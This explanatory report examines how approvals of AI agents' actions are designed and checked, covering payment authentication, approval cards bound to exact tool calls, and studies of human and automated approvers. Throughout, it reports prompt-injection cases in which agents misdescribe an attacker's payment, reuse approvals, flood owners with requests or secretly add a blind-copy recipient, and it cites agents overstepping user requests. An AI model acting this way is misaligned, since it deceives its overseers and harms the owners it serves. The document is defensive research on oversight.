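A standing permission is an approval given in advance for later actions of the same kind. Recurring payments are the payment equivalent. Under current EU rules, the customer passes SCA when setting up or changing a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, and later payments in the series can go through without it. The planned regulation would also cover recurring transfers of varying amounts, provided the customer and payee have agreed how often payments are due and how the amounts can vary.

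AWS recommends limiting each of an agent's permissions to a specific command, resource or pattern of inputs. The owner should be able to inspect and withdraw each permission, and high-risk actions should either be ineligible for these permissions or need regular reconfirmation. AWS advises against permissions that cover every future action of a given type, because they remove human oversight from all those actions.

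The gateway's "allow similar" permissions are narrower still. Each applies to one tool in one session, with an expiry date, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. The owner can leave some free text open, and the amount up to a cap, but must fix the recipient, account, file path and web address. The gateway writes the terms, so the agent can't widen them. A standing permission also can't satisfy the check triggered when the agent exceeds its cumulative limit. These restrictions limit the damage from a carelessly granted permission.

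### The invoice and the database

The triggers perform very differently in the two running examples:

| Trigger | Paying the 4,800-euro invoice | Deleting the production database |
|---|---|---|
| Amount above a threshold | Works if the threshold is below 4,800 euros | No amount to compare |
| First-time recipient | Catches a fraudster's new account number | No recipient |
| Fixed list of action types | Works, but also holds routine payments | Works if the rule can tell live data from test data |
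| Cumulative limit | Useful against many small invoices | Too late after one call |
| Standing permission | Reasonable for a known account, up to a cap | Should not be available |

For the invoice, the company could let the agent pay known accounts up to a monthly total but require it to ask before paying any new account, whatever the amount. For the database, it could require approval for any deletion of live data and let the agent delete test copies without asking. The rule has to identify live data by a label the agent can't edit, because one of the mistakes it should catch is the agent confusing live data with a test copy.

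The value of a check depends on both the probability and the size of the loss. If an action has probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, a check that costs *c* and always catches the harm is worthwhile when the expected loss, *pL*, is greater than *c*. Suppose a check takes two euros' worth of the owner's time. If a routine 4,800-euro payment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fraudulent, the expected loss is 48 cents, so the check isn't worthwhile. If a new account number raises the chance to 1 in 100, the expected loss is 48 euros, so the check is worthwhile.

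Value thresholds therefore carry over well to payments and purchases, especially when the check also considers the recipient. They need some care with subscriptions, where the first charge may be a small part of the total cost, and with purchases that commit the company to something else, such as a contract.

A deletion, unlike a payment, has no stated amount, but a rough estimate of the loss is often enough. If losing the production database would cost about 500,000 euros and the chance of a mistake is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 50 euros. A two-euro check would be worthwhile even if that estimate were ten times too high. The difficult cases are those where the value is unclear, such as a folder of old project files that may be worthless or may contain the only copy of a signed contract. File size is a poor guide to value, so a period in which deleted files can be recovered is probably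 better here than a threshold for extra checks.

Disclosure is harder still, because a recovery period doesn't help once a stranger has read the file. Counting records can catch the export of a whole customer list, but leaking a single medical record or password can do more harm than leaking a thousand postal addresses. A company can label sensitive data and require approval before it leaves, but the agent may summarise a confidential document in its own words, and the summary doesn't automatically carry the label. For an agent that handles such data, it is safer to require approval for any message to a recipient outside a short list.

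## What must an approval show and commit to, and how should it reach the approver?

An approval should cover one exact action. The approver needs to see every detail that could make the action harmful, in words the agent did not write, and the approval should become void if any of those details changes. European law already requires this for the amount and payee of an online payment. Most of an agent's other actions have more details that matter, and the standards for presenting these requests to the owner are incomplete.

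### Dynamic linking

Dynamic linking gives a bank four duties:

1. Tell the payer the amount and the payee.
2. Generate an authentication code that is specific to both.
3. Accept the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
4. Treat the code as invalid if either of them changes.

The bank may also accept each code only once, so nobody can reuse yesterday's approval for an identical payment today.

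Suppose the owner of the small company types a supplier's account number into online banking, and malware on the laptop replaces it before the order reaches the bank. A code that proves only that the owner has their phone would let the altered payment through. With dynamic linking, the bank's app shows the account number that the bank received, so the owner may notice the change. If the malware replaces the number after the owner has approved the payment, the code no longer matches the payment and the bank rejects it.

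The bank must also protect the displayed details from tampering at every stage. Otherwise, a customer can approve one payment while looking at another, as happened in the tests of German banking apps.

Two special cases are useful for thinking about agents. When the final amount of a card payment is still unknown, as with a hotel deposit, the code covers the amount the payer agrees to have blocked on the card. When a company approves a batch of transfers, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but it needn't fix each payee's share. If a company approves 10,000 euros for two suppliers, a code that meets only this minimum would match any split between them. An agent that bundles several actions into one request creates the same problem, so the approval should cover each action.

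### What you see is what you sign

The designers of digital signatures had a similar aim, known as "what you see is what you sign". In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call this phrase "intrinsically wrong", because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one possible representation of them. The objection is correct, and it means the signer has to trust the program that turns the bits into words on a screen.

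Estonians have made hundreds of millions of electronic signatures with their national ID cards. When they sign through a browser, the website supplies a hash and the card signs it, but the holder can't check which document the hash came from. *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* describes this as blind signing. It is convenient, but it doesn't protect people from a website that substitutes a different document.

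An ordinary passkey can also sign payment details without showing them to the payer. When a website asks for a signature, it sends a challenge, normally a random number that prevents reuse of an old signature. A bank could put the payment details in the challenge for the passkey to sign, but the passkey standard doesn't require the phone to display them. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft from the consortium that sets web standards, gives this as one reason not to put payment details in the challenge. Regulators may want evidence that the payer saw the details. Each bank would also have to invent its own format.

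The draft's solution is to have the browser display the payment. The shop's website passes the payee and amount to the browser, which shows them in its own window and asks for the passkey. The browser includes these details in the data the passkey signs, and the bank checks those details. The shop's page can't cover or alter the window, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2024), a white paper from the industry group behind passkeys. At the end of 2024, only Chrome and Edge supported the method.

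This improves on a window that the shop draws, but the payer still has to trust the browser. The method also covers only payments, with no equivalent window for deleting a database or sending a confidential file.

### Three ways to approve the invoice

Now suppose a forged email has misled the company's agent, and its tool call would send 4,800 euros to a fraudster's account. Kodathala and colleagues compare three ways to ask the owner:

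- **A "yes" in the agent's own chat.** The agent asks, "Shall I pay the supplier's invoice for 4,800 euros?", and the owner agrees. Both the question and the answer are within the agent's reach.
- **A phone prompt that the agent wrote.** The same question appears on the owner's phone. The agent can't press the button there, but it still chose the words, so the owner approves a description that may not match the payment.
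- **A card that separate software built from the tool call.** The card shows the actual account number and amount, and warns that the company has never paid this account before. The owner's phone signs the approval, which works once and only for this payment.

When a bank asks a customer to confirm a transfer, it writes the prompt from the order it has received. A phone prompt to approve an agent's action may look like the same procedure because it arrives on a separate device and may require a fingerprint, but those features don't show that the prompt was written in the same way.

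Even with a card built from the tool call, the owner still has to notice the wrong account number.

### How Agent Step-Up works

Agent Step-Up is the design that Kodathala and colleagues built in October 2026 to test this kind of card. Its gateway runs on a separate machine and holds the credentials for the bank, so the agent can't make the payment on its own. For the invoice, it works as follows:

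1. The agent sends the gateway its tool call, with an optional explanation.
2. The gateway rewrites the call as a canonical description, a standard form in which the same content is always written the same way. The description contains the tool, the kind of action, every argument, every recipient, the session and an expiry time. It leaves out the agent's explanation.
3. The gateway computes a digest of the description, which is a hash of fixed length.
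4. The gateway's policy allows the action, refuses it or requires approval. If it requires approval, the gateway stores the description and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The owner opens the gateway's approval page on their phone. The page shows a card that the gateway has built from the stored description.
6. The owner unlocks their passkey, which signs a challenge that contains the digest.
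7. The gateway checks the signature and keeps it as a receipt.
8. The agent comes back with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored description.

The last step matters because the agent could return with arguments that differ from the approved ones. If it does, the gateway refuses the request and executes nothing.

The canonical form is necessary because software can write the same action in several ways, for example by listing the arguments in a different order or capitalising an email address. Without a canonical form, the same action could have different digests, and the gateway would reject a legitimate request.

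In simplified notation, the gateway computes:

*h* = H(*D*)

*c* = H(label, *h*, *id*, *n*, *g*)

Here, H is the hash function SHA-256, *D* is the canonical description, *h* is its digest, and *c* is the challenge that the passkey signs. The label marks the challenge as an approval, *id* is the reference number, and *n* is a random number that the gateway uses only once. If the owner also grants a standing permission, *g* is the digest of its terms. Changing one digit of the account number changes *h* and therefore *c*, so the signature no longer matches. The chance that a given different payment has the same digest is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

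The design therefore puts the details in the passkey's challenge, which W3C advises against for payments. Kodathala and colleagues had little choice if they wanted to use ordinary passkeys for every kind of action. As a result, the owner has to trust the gateway's page to show the right card.

The gateway follows several rules when it builds the card:

- The title lists every recipient and account, including people who only receive a copy.
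- Values appear in quotation marks with their type, so that two different actions never produce the same card.
- Invisible characters become visible, and long values are shortened with a warning and a button to expand them.
- Names that the agent chose appear in a section of their own, so they can't pass for the gateway's labels.
- The agent's explanation sits in a closed box that the gateway marks as untrusted.

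These steps take the gateway a few milliseconds on a laptop. Nearly all the delay is the time the owner takes to find the phone, read the card and decide.

Kodathala and colleagues credit earlier designs, including one from Microsoft, with tying an approval to the digest of an exact action. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator also does this, by having the passkey sign a hash that covers the action, the service's address, the service's own challenge and the owner's mandate. The service checks the approval itself, so it doesn't have to trust a gateway, but it must support the protocol. Agent Step-Up can work without any support from the service, because the gateway makes the call. But the gateway holds the credentials for everything the agent does, so the company has to guard it very well.

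### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove several properties of a mathematical model of Agent Step-Up. In this model, the attacker controls the agent completely, sees every signature and everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message. The proof covers any number of sessions. Its main results are:

- If the gateway executes an action under an approval, the owner approved that same action beforehand.
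- Each approval leads to at most one execution.
- Anyone with the owner's public key can verify that the owner's passkey signed that exact digest.

The first of these results depends on three assumptions:

- **The owner decides from the card.** They must rely on the details that the gateway wrote and not on the agent's explanation.
- **Only the owner can register their first passkey.** Otherwise the agent could register one of its own and approve its own requests.
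- **The approval page is honest.** It must show the card that belongs to the challenge the passkey signs, since the passkey itself displays nothing.

The researchers also removed each assumption in turn, and each time Tamarin found an attack. All three are therefore necessary.

A company can do a lot to make the last two assumptions true. It can register passkeys in person or with a one-time code that the agent can't read, and it can keep the approval page on a well-protected machine. But it can't guarantee that a busy owner will base the decision on what the card shows.

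If the owner relies on the agent's explanation instead, the signature is still valid. The company has a receipt proving that the owner's passkey signed the payment to the fraudster, although the owner thought they were paying the supplier. Banks have treated customers who passed SCA as having authorised the payment, and a company could make the same mistake with its employees.

The proof also assumes that the gateway and the phone are secure, and that the agent can reach the bank only through the gateway. If a developer leaves a bank credential on the agent's machine, the agent can bypass the gateway. Tamarin checked a model of the protocol, not the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of code, which could contain mistakes that the model lacks. The researchers tested the code separately, including the rule that different actions produce different cards.

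### How much binding and display help

Binding an approval to the exact action stops an agent from using it for a different one. In four of the scripted tests, the agent tried to change or reuse an approval after the owner had given it. All four attempts succeeded every time when the approval covered only the session, but none succeeded against Agent Step-Up with a simulated approver who read the main details. There were only 20 trials of each, which would be weak evidence alone, but the proof also covers most of these cases. Kodathala and colleagues had expected this result because binding removes the opportunity for such attempts instead of making them less likely to succeed.

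Binding doesn't help if the owner approves a bad action in the first place. To measure the effect of the display, the researchers replayed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent requested the attacker's action but described it as the one the user had asked for. Both approvers were simulated. One compared everything on the card with the task, and the other believed the agent's text whenever it was on the screen. These are the attacks' success rates:

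| What the approver sees | Approver who compares the card with the task | Approver who trusts the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| Amount and payee only | 5% | 18% |
| Full card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Full card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

For the approver who compared the card with the task, the full card cut the success rate from 54% (95% confidence interval 42% to 65%) to 3% (0% to 11%). The remaining 3% never reached the approver. For the approver who trusted the agent's text, the full card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation.

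These numbers don't predict how people would behave. The researchers programmed the trusting approver to decide from the agent's text and ignore the rest of the card. The approver that compared everything never missed a difference, which makes it more reliable than any person. Real owners presumably fall between the two, and their attention will vary from day to day.

Still, the results are a good argument for leaving the agent's explanation off the card. Removing it meant that it couldn't mislead the trusting approver, and the careful approver did just as well without it. When the approver trusted the agent, even the card with only two fields did better than the full card with an explanation.

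The explanation can be useful when an owner doesn't remember requesting a payment and wants to know why the agent is making it. The card could instead show the owner's original instruction, provided the gateway receives it directly from the owner, because an agent passing it on could change it.

### Why an email needs more fields than a payment

Approval of a bank transfer needs to cover only the amount and payee, because a transfer just moves money from one account to another. Those two details determine how much the payer can lose and who receives it. The reference line matters for bookkeeping, but a mistake there rarely costs much.

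An email can't be summarized as briefly, because it can go to the right person and still do harm through its text, an attachment or an extra recipient. Kodathala and colleagues tested a card that showed only a payee and an amount, leaving out an email's subject, text and any additional recipients, although the gateway still bound every argument. This time the agent described its actions truthfully, and the simulated approver read the main details but sometimes missed a difference. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with this card and 6% with the full one. The researchers chose how often the approver would miss a difference, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

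A shell command is harder still. It is a line of text that tells the operating system to run a program, and its effect depends on where it runs. A command that empties the current folder is harmless in a folder of temporary files and disastrous in one that holds customer records. The table shows what a card might need for different actions:

| Action | What the card should show | What can still go wrong |
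|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | Amount, currency, payee's name and account number, whether the account is new | The account belongs to a fraudster |
| Email | Every recipient, subject, full text, attachments | The owner skims a long message |
| Shell command | Full command, machine, folder, user account | The command runs a script whose contents the card doesn't show |
| Database deletion | Exact database, whether it is live, date of the last backup | Someone starts using the database after the approval |

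An approval can commit to every argument without giving the owner more to read, because the digest is the same length for a two-line payment as for a forty-page contract. But each additional field shown on the card takes some attention away from the others. A sensible design therefore commits to everything, puts the details most likely to reveal harm at the top, and keeps the rest one tap away. Hiding a field is still risky, because the signature stops anyone from changing it later but doesn't help if it was harmful from the start.

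Some of the information on the card has to come from outside the tool call. A call to delete a database may contain only the database's name, so the gateway would have to query the cloud provider to find out whether customers are using it and when it was last backed up. If the gateway relied on the agent for these facts, the card would again be partly the agent's description.

An action's effect can also change between approval and execution. An administrator may correctly approve the deletion of an unused database at 9 a.m., and a colleague may start using it at noon. The approval still matches because the tool call and its digest haven't changed. A short expiry time reduces this risk, and the gateway could also check that the database is still unused just before the deletion. For scripts, the description could include a hash of the script's contents, so that editing the file would void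 the approval.

### Sending the question to the owner's phone

The approval request also has to reach the owner while the agent waits. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard for this. The software that needs approval contacts an authorisation server, the service that issues access tokens. The server sends a prompt to the owner's phone. If the owner approves, the server issues a token that the agent can use to make the API call.

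CIBA alone doesn't determine what the prompt contains. Another standard, rich authorisation requests, adds structured details of the permission, such as a payment of 4,800 euros to a particular account. Together they can show the owner a specific question on a separate device, and companies already use both for agents.

According to Kodathala and colleagues, the approval prompt has two limitations. Its details come from the software that makes the request, and if that software copies them from the agent's description, the prompt is no more reliable than any other text the agent wrote. The details should come from the tool call itself, and the service that carries out the action should check that the call matches them.

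The result is also a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, rather than the owner's signature on the details, so a later dispute would depend on the authorisation server's records. That is probably acceptable for most companies, since they already trust this server with their logins. They can make a stolen token much less useful by tying it to a key that the thief doesn't have, as Ganesan proposes.

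### Asking for a fresh login

A token can remain valid long after its owner has left the keyboard. RFC 9470, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lets a service ask for a more recent or stronger login. The final draft, the IETF's *OAuth Authn Challenge* (2023), describes the sequence, which would look like this for the production database:

1. The agent requests the deletion and presents a token that its administrator obtained six hours ago.
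2. The cloud provider finds the login too old and refuses. Its reply specifies the maximum age of the login in seconds, the kind of authentication it needs, or both.
3. The agent's software sends the administrator to the authorisation server's login page with these requirements.
4. The administrator logs in again, and the agent retries with a new token.

WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that the standard doesn't cover how a service decides whether an action needs a fresh login. Services base that decision on the kinds of triggers that banks and gateways use.

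A fresh login shows who was present, how they proved their identity and when, but not that they knew about the deletion. An administrator may see an unexpected login page, assume the session has expired and log in out of habit. The service should therefore combine the fresh login with a card that shows the action.

### Approval in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which South describes as leading in adoption. Its current version, from July 2026, includes a "Step-Up Authorization Flow" for requesting additional scopes, which are named permissions such as "write files". This is different from step-up verification in payments. If a token lacks the scope for an action, the server rejects the request and lists the scopes it needs. The agent's software then requests a token with the old and new scopes combined and tries again.

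An agent's permission to act doesn't show that a person has recently confirmed anything. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to delete a production database. The user granted it administrator rights three hours earlier, so its token is sufficient and the deletion goes ahead. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard way for the server to ask for a fresh login first. WorkOS has a commercial interest in this gap, but the gap is real: RFC 9470 is absent from the list of standards in the protocol's *Authorization* (2026).

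Using the scope procedure as a substitute would be worse than doing nothing. If a server reports a missing permission when the action instead needs a person's attention, the agent's software responds by requesting more permissions. These permissions also accumulate over a long task because, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the July version has the software keep earlier scopes when it requests new ones. This prevents the agent from losing access it still needs, but an agent that needed permission to delete one file may still have that permission hours later.

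WorkOS suggests adding RFC 9470 to MCP, which already has a similar pattern in which the server refuses a request and the client gets authorisation and tries again. That seems worth doing, but authorisation servers would also have to support the fresh login that RFC 9470 can require, and the owner would still need to see the action they were approving.

### Approval in a browser

The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* describes two modes in which a server can ask the user a question during a tool call. In form mode, the question and answer pass through the client, the program that connects the agent to the server. Servers may not use this mode to collect passwords or payment credentials. In URL mode, the client shows the user a web address and, with the user's consent, opens it in a browser. Whatever the user does there goes directly to the server.

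URL mode is much better suited to approving a dangerous action, because the server can write the card itself and collect the answer without the agent's involvement. When the client reports that the user accepted, the user has only agreed to open the page, so the server must check its own records to find out whether they completed the approval. It must also verify that the person who opened the page is the agent's owner, since someone else could have received the link.

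WorkOS recommends tying each browser approval to three things:

- the user, whom the server identifies from the verified token and never from anything the agent supplies
- the exact operation, including a hash of its arguments
- a fresh login

The approval should also expire quickly and work only once. This is close to Agent Step-Up, but here the server keeps a record of the approval instead of a signature over the action.

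Not every client supports both modes, according to Vercel, a web hosting company. MCP also forbids a server from using URL mode to authorise users' access to that server. WorkOS thinks that asking an already authorised user to confirm one action is different, but notes that the specification doesn't define the boundary.

The page should also open on a device whose screen and buttons the agent can't control, such as a phone or a suitably isolated laptop.

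### Who should write the card

The service that carries out an action should usually write the card, because it can show exactly what it has received and what it will do. For the 4,800-euro invoice, the bank's app already shows the amount and payee from the order the bank holds, and the agent can't change either. If the bank asks for approval every time and the agent can't access the owner's phone, a second approval request from the company's own gateway would add little except information the bank lacks, such as whether the account number matches the one in the supplier's contract.

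Few other services have an equivalent. A cloud provider could build a card for deleting a database, since it knows whether the database is in use and when it was last backed up. Until providers offer this, a company has to run its own gateway and give it the only credentials that can delete live data.

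## Will whoever approves notice a bad request?

People often miss bad requests. In one experiment, 82 of 100 online banking users confirmed a transfer to the wrong account. In another, 910 of 1,053 software testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Automated approvers do much better if they can see the exact action, but they also make mistakes, some of them on the same requests that people miss.

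### Bank customers and altered transfers

Dynamic linking protects customers only if they compare the details on their phone with the payment they meant to make. Researchers have tested whether customers do this by changing the payee's account number after the customer enters it.

AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) ran an early test, described in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*. According to Haupert (2019), whose doctoral thesis *Sicherheit mobiler Bankgeschäfte zwischen Innovation und Regulierung* reviews this research, participants made ten transfers on a mock banking site, with emails standing in for the bank's text messages. Two of the transfers went to an altered account number. When one of its eight digits was different, 61% of participants missed it, and when five were different, 21% did. The participants knew the study was about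 security, which probably made them more careful than usual. Dropouts also reduced the sample from 92 people to 75 by the first alteration and 53 by the second.

Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, examined the same problem without warning people about it. Haupert's thesis describes an experiment with 100 employees of a German software company, who thought they were judging how easy different confirmation methods were to use:

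1. Each participant, alone in a room, paid an invoice by bank transfer. Nothing was wrong with this one.
2. They then paid a second invoice and confirmed it with the method they used at their own bank, which was a code from a text message, a card reader or an app.
3. When they submitted the second transfer, a browser extension replaced the payee's account number. The new number differed in 16 of its 22 characters, and the amount stayed the same.
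4. The text message, reader or app showed the new number. So did the web page that asked for the code.

The researchers also recorded whether participants looked at the invoice while confirming each transfer:

| Looked at the invoice while confirming | Participants | Missed the altered number |
|---|---|---|
| Neither transfer | 57 | 56 |
| Only the first | 24 | 21 |
| Only the second | 8 | 3 |
| Both | 11 | 2 |

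The web page repeated the payment details only for the second transfer. Many of the 24 people who looked at the invoice only the first time seem to have compared their phone with that page instead of with the invoice. Of the 21 who missed the change, 19 said afterwards that they had checked the transfer, but they were probably comparing two copies of the same false number. Most German banks displayed the details on this page at the time, which encouraged customers to make the wrong comparison. The study had no control group whose second page left out the details, so some participants may instead have become less careful after an uneventful first transfer.

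The method of confirmation also mattered. Among people who used text messages, 92% missed the altered number, compared with 77% of those with a card reader and 67% of those with an app. Haupert suspects that layout partly explains this, because the app showed the details in a table, whereas the text message put everything on one line that ended with the code. Participants used their usual method, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although the pattern was the same among technical staff alone. People with IT jobs missed the change 77% of the time, and the others missed it 96% of the time. Years of experience with online banking made no significant difference.

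The participants weren't risking their own money, so real customers may be more careful. But most of the participants knew more about computers than the average customer. In a 2016 laboratory study by Hartl and Schmuntzsch, which Haupert also reviews, the 25 participants missed 71% of altered transfers.

The forged invoice in the small company example is harder to detect than any of these alterations. Haupert points out that if someone changes the invoice itself, a customer can check every digit against it and find nothing wrong. Even the nine people who looked at both invoices and caught the altered number would probably have paid the fraudster if the invoice itself had been forged.

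*Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) argues that people shouldn't have to make the comparison themselves, because repeatedly checking long numbers is tedious and leads to apathy. It proposes that the customer photograph the computer screen with a phone, which would read the payment details and compare them with the bank's message. The phone read 49 of 60 test photographs correctly, which is too few for everyday banking. Automatic comparison suits agents better, because a gateway already has the account number as data and can compare it with the company's supplier records.

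### Prompts that people did not start

Many companies let employees log in by tapping "approve" on their phones. An attacker who has a stolen password can trigger the approval prompt repeatedly. As Kodathala and colleagues note, the employee may eventually approve a login they did not start, perhaps to stop the interruptions or because they assume the system is malfunctioning.

Number matching is a common remedy: the login page displays a number, and the employee has to type it into the phone. An employee who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they can't approve it by reflex. An attacker can still phone the employee, pretend to be from IT and read the number out, but this takes more effort and gives the employee another chance to become suspicious.

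Number matching would help less with agents than with logins. An employee who isn't logging in should refuse every login prompt, but an agent's owner started the task and expects some requests. If the agent's chat showed the number, the owner would copy it to the phone whether the payment was good or bad. Copying it would show that the owner was following this task, but not that they had checked the account.

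A better check would ask the owner for something they can get only by making the right comparison. Haupert suggests that when a customer pays a saved payee, the bank could hide part of the account number and have the customer type in the missing part. For the 4,800-euro invoice, the approval card could ask for the last four digits of the account number in the supplier's contract. This would be too tedious for every payment but reasonable for a new account.

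An agent can also send its owner too many requests. Kodathala and colleagues tested seven programs that developers use to run agents, and none limited how many approval requests an agent could send during a run. Their own gateway allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Even with these limits, repeated requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a modelled human. Limits reduce the number of attempts, but any remaining attempt can still arrive at a bad time for the owner.

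### How people approve agents' actions

The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's report on a study by Anthropic. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. Some had apparently switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo, but stepping in after the agent has deleted a production database is too late.

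These figures don't prove that experience makes people complacent. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, according to Anthropic's text as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Part of the increase may therefore come from people changing a setting that never suited them. People who use an agent 750 times may also have been more trusting from the start.

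Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a perfect approver would also accept nearly all of them. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

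Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated approver blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

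Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated approver the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on somebody else's project, and administrators might be more careful with their own company's database. But the gap is so large that the automated approver would probably still do better even if administrators caught several times as many bad commands as the testers did.

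Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier tasks. The comparison also leaves out all unflagged sessions.

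People try to pay more attention when the danger is greater. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely they monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. But a forged invoice doesn't feel risky, because it looks like the thirty genuine invoices before it.

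### Fewer prompts are not always better

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways to control an agent. The 113 participants, who had no professional background in software, supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second relied on a model to review them. A third wrote rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

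The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but provided the least protection. They blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than case-by-case approval did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), and about 15 points fewer than the model did (3 to 26). Yan's figures imply that the rules blocked about 40% of these actions, the model about 55% and case-by-case approval about 60%. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan included the time people spent setting them up.

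The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. People in this group personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, and the other 15 went through automatically. Yan compared the designs as a whole, so the comparison doesn't show why people who had written rules approved more of the excessive actions. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

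Yan's participants blocked about 60% of bad actions by hand, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, probably because bad actions were more common in Yan's study. It had only 18 actions, more than a third of them bad, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a long series of ordinary ones. People generally get worse at spotting something as it becomes rarer, and for most owners harmful requests should be much rarer than in either study.

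A simulation by Kodathala and colleagues also suggests that reducing the number of prompts has a cost. They modelled an approver who becomes more likely to say yes with each prompt in a session of ten tasks:

| What needs approval | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| Everything | 35% |
| Only amounts and new payees | 31% |

The selective policy did slightly better than asking about everything. The approver made fewer mistakes, but most of the attacks that still succeeded bypassed them, with 25 of the 31 percentage points coming from actions that no longer triggered a prompt. The researchers assumed how quickly fatigue sets in, and the ranking changes with that assumption. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that a company that removes a prompt needs another control on the actions the prompt covered, such as a ban or an automated approver.

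### How well automated approvers do

Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models from nine vendors a set of 34 requests to judge. Of these, 23 were attacks and 11 were harmless requests that looked a little suspicious. The models saw either the agent's own description of the action or a trusted card, which the gateway had built from the tool call:

| What the models saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
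|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| The trusted card | 98% | 16% |
| The trusted card, not counting refusals that cited a placeholder | At least 92% | About 2% |

From the description alone, the models caught between 13% and 52% of the attacks. With the card, every model caught at least 90%.

The stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless cards was a flaw in the test material. The researchers had used placeholders instead of real text in messages and files. The card displayed the placeholder but the agent's description didn't mention it, and many models reasonably objected that a placeholder was not the report the user had asked for. The flaw explains little of the improvement in catching attacks, since only 81 of 1,348 correct refusals mentioned it. It does show that a more detailed card gives an approver more to object to, so companies should test their cards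 with realistic content.

An automated approver with a 98% success rate on 23 handmade attacks may stop a smaller share in practice, because a real attacker can keep adjusting a request until it gets through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows that actions an agent takes on its own initiative can also be hard to judge.

Anthropic's automated approver examines actions in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same evidence more carefully and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far:

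| | Harmless actions blocked | Excessive actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms. When the approver blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer alternative, and a person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. False alarms are inevitable when harm is rare, but most of them therefore just make the agent try again, without involving a person.

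In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed set of code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A person approving on the user's behalf can make the same mistake, but the user knows what they meant.

Anthropic's newer prompt-injection tests provide little evidence of how well its automated approver works, because almost no attacks succeeded even without it. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with the approver on, and none succeeded. With the approver off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average. The firm's results for a competing product are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% of the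 time with OpenAI's automated reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

### Is one model an independent check on another?

Two approvers can fail for the same reason, just as two authentication factors on one phone can. If each approver misses 10% of bad requests and their errors are unrelated, 1% of bad requests get past both. That rises to 5% if the second approver misses half of the bad requests that the first one missed.

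Asking the same model again is unlikely to help much. When Kodathala and colleagues asked each model to judge every request three times, with some randomness in its answers, all three answers matched for at least 91% of requests, so a majority vote would seldom have changed the result.

Models from different makers can also fail together when they are missing the same information. In one test, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added an outsider as a blind-copy recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, and all 15 refused it when they saw the card. Adding another model that saw only the description would not have helped.

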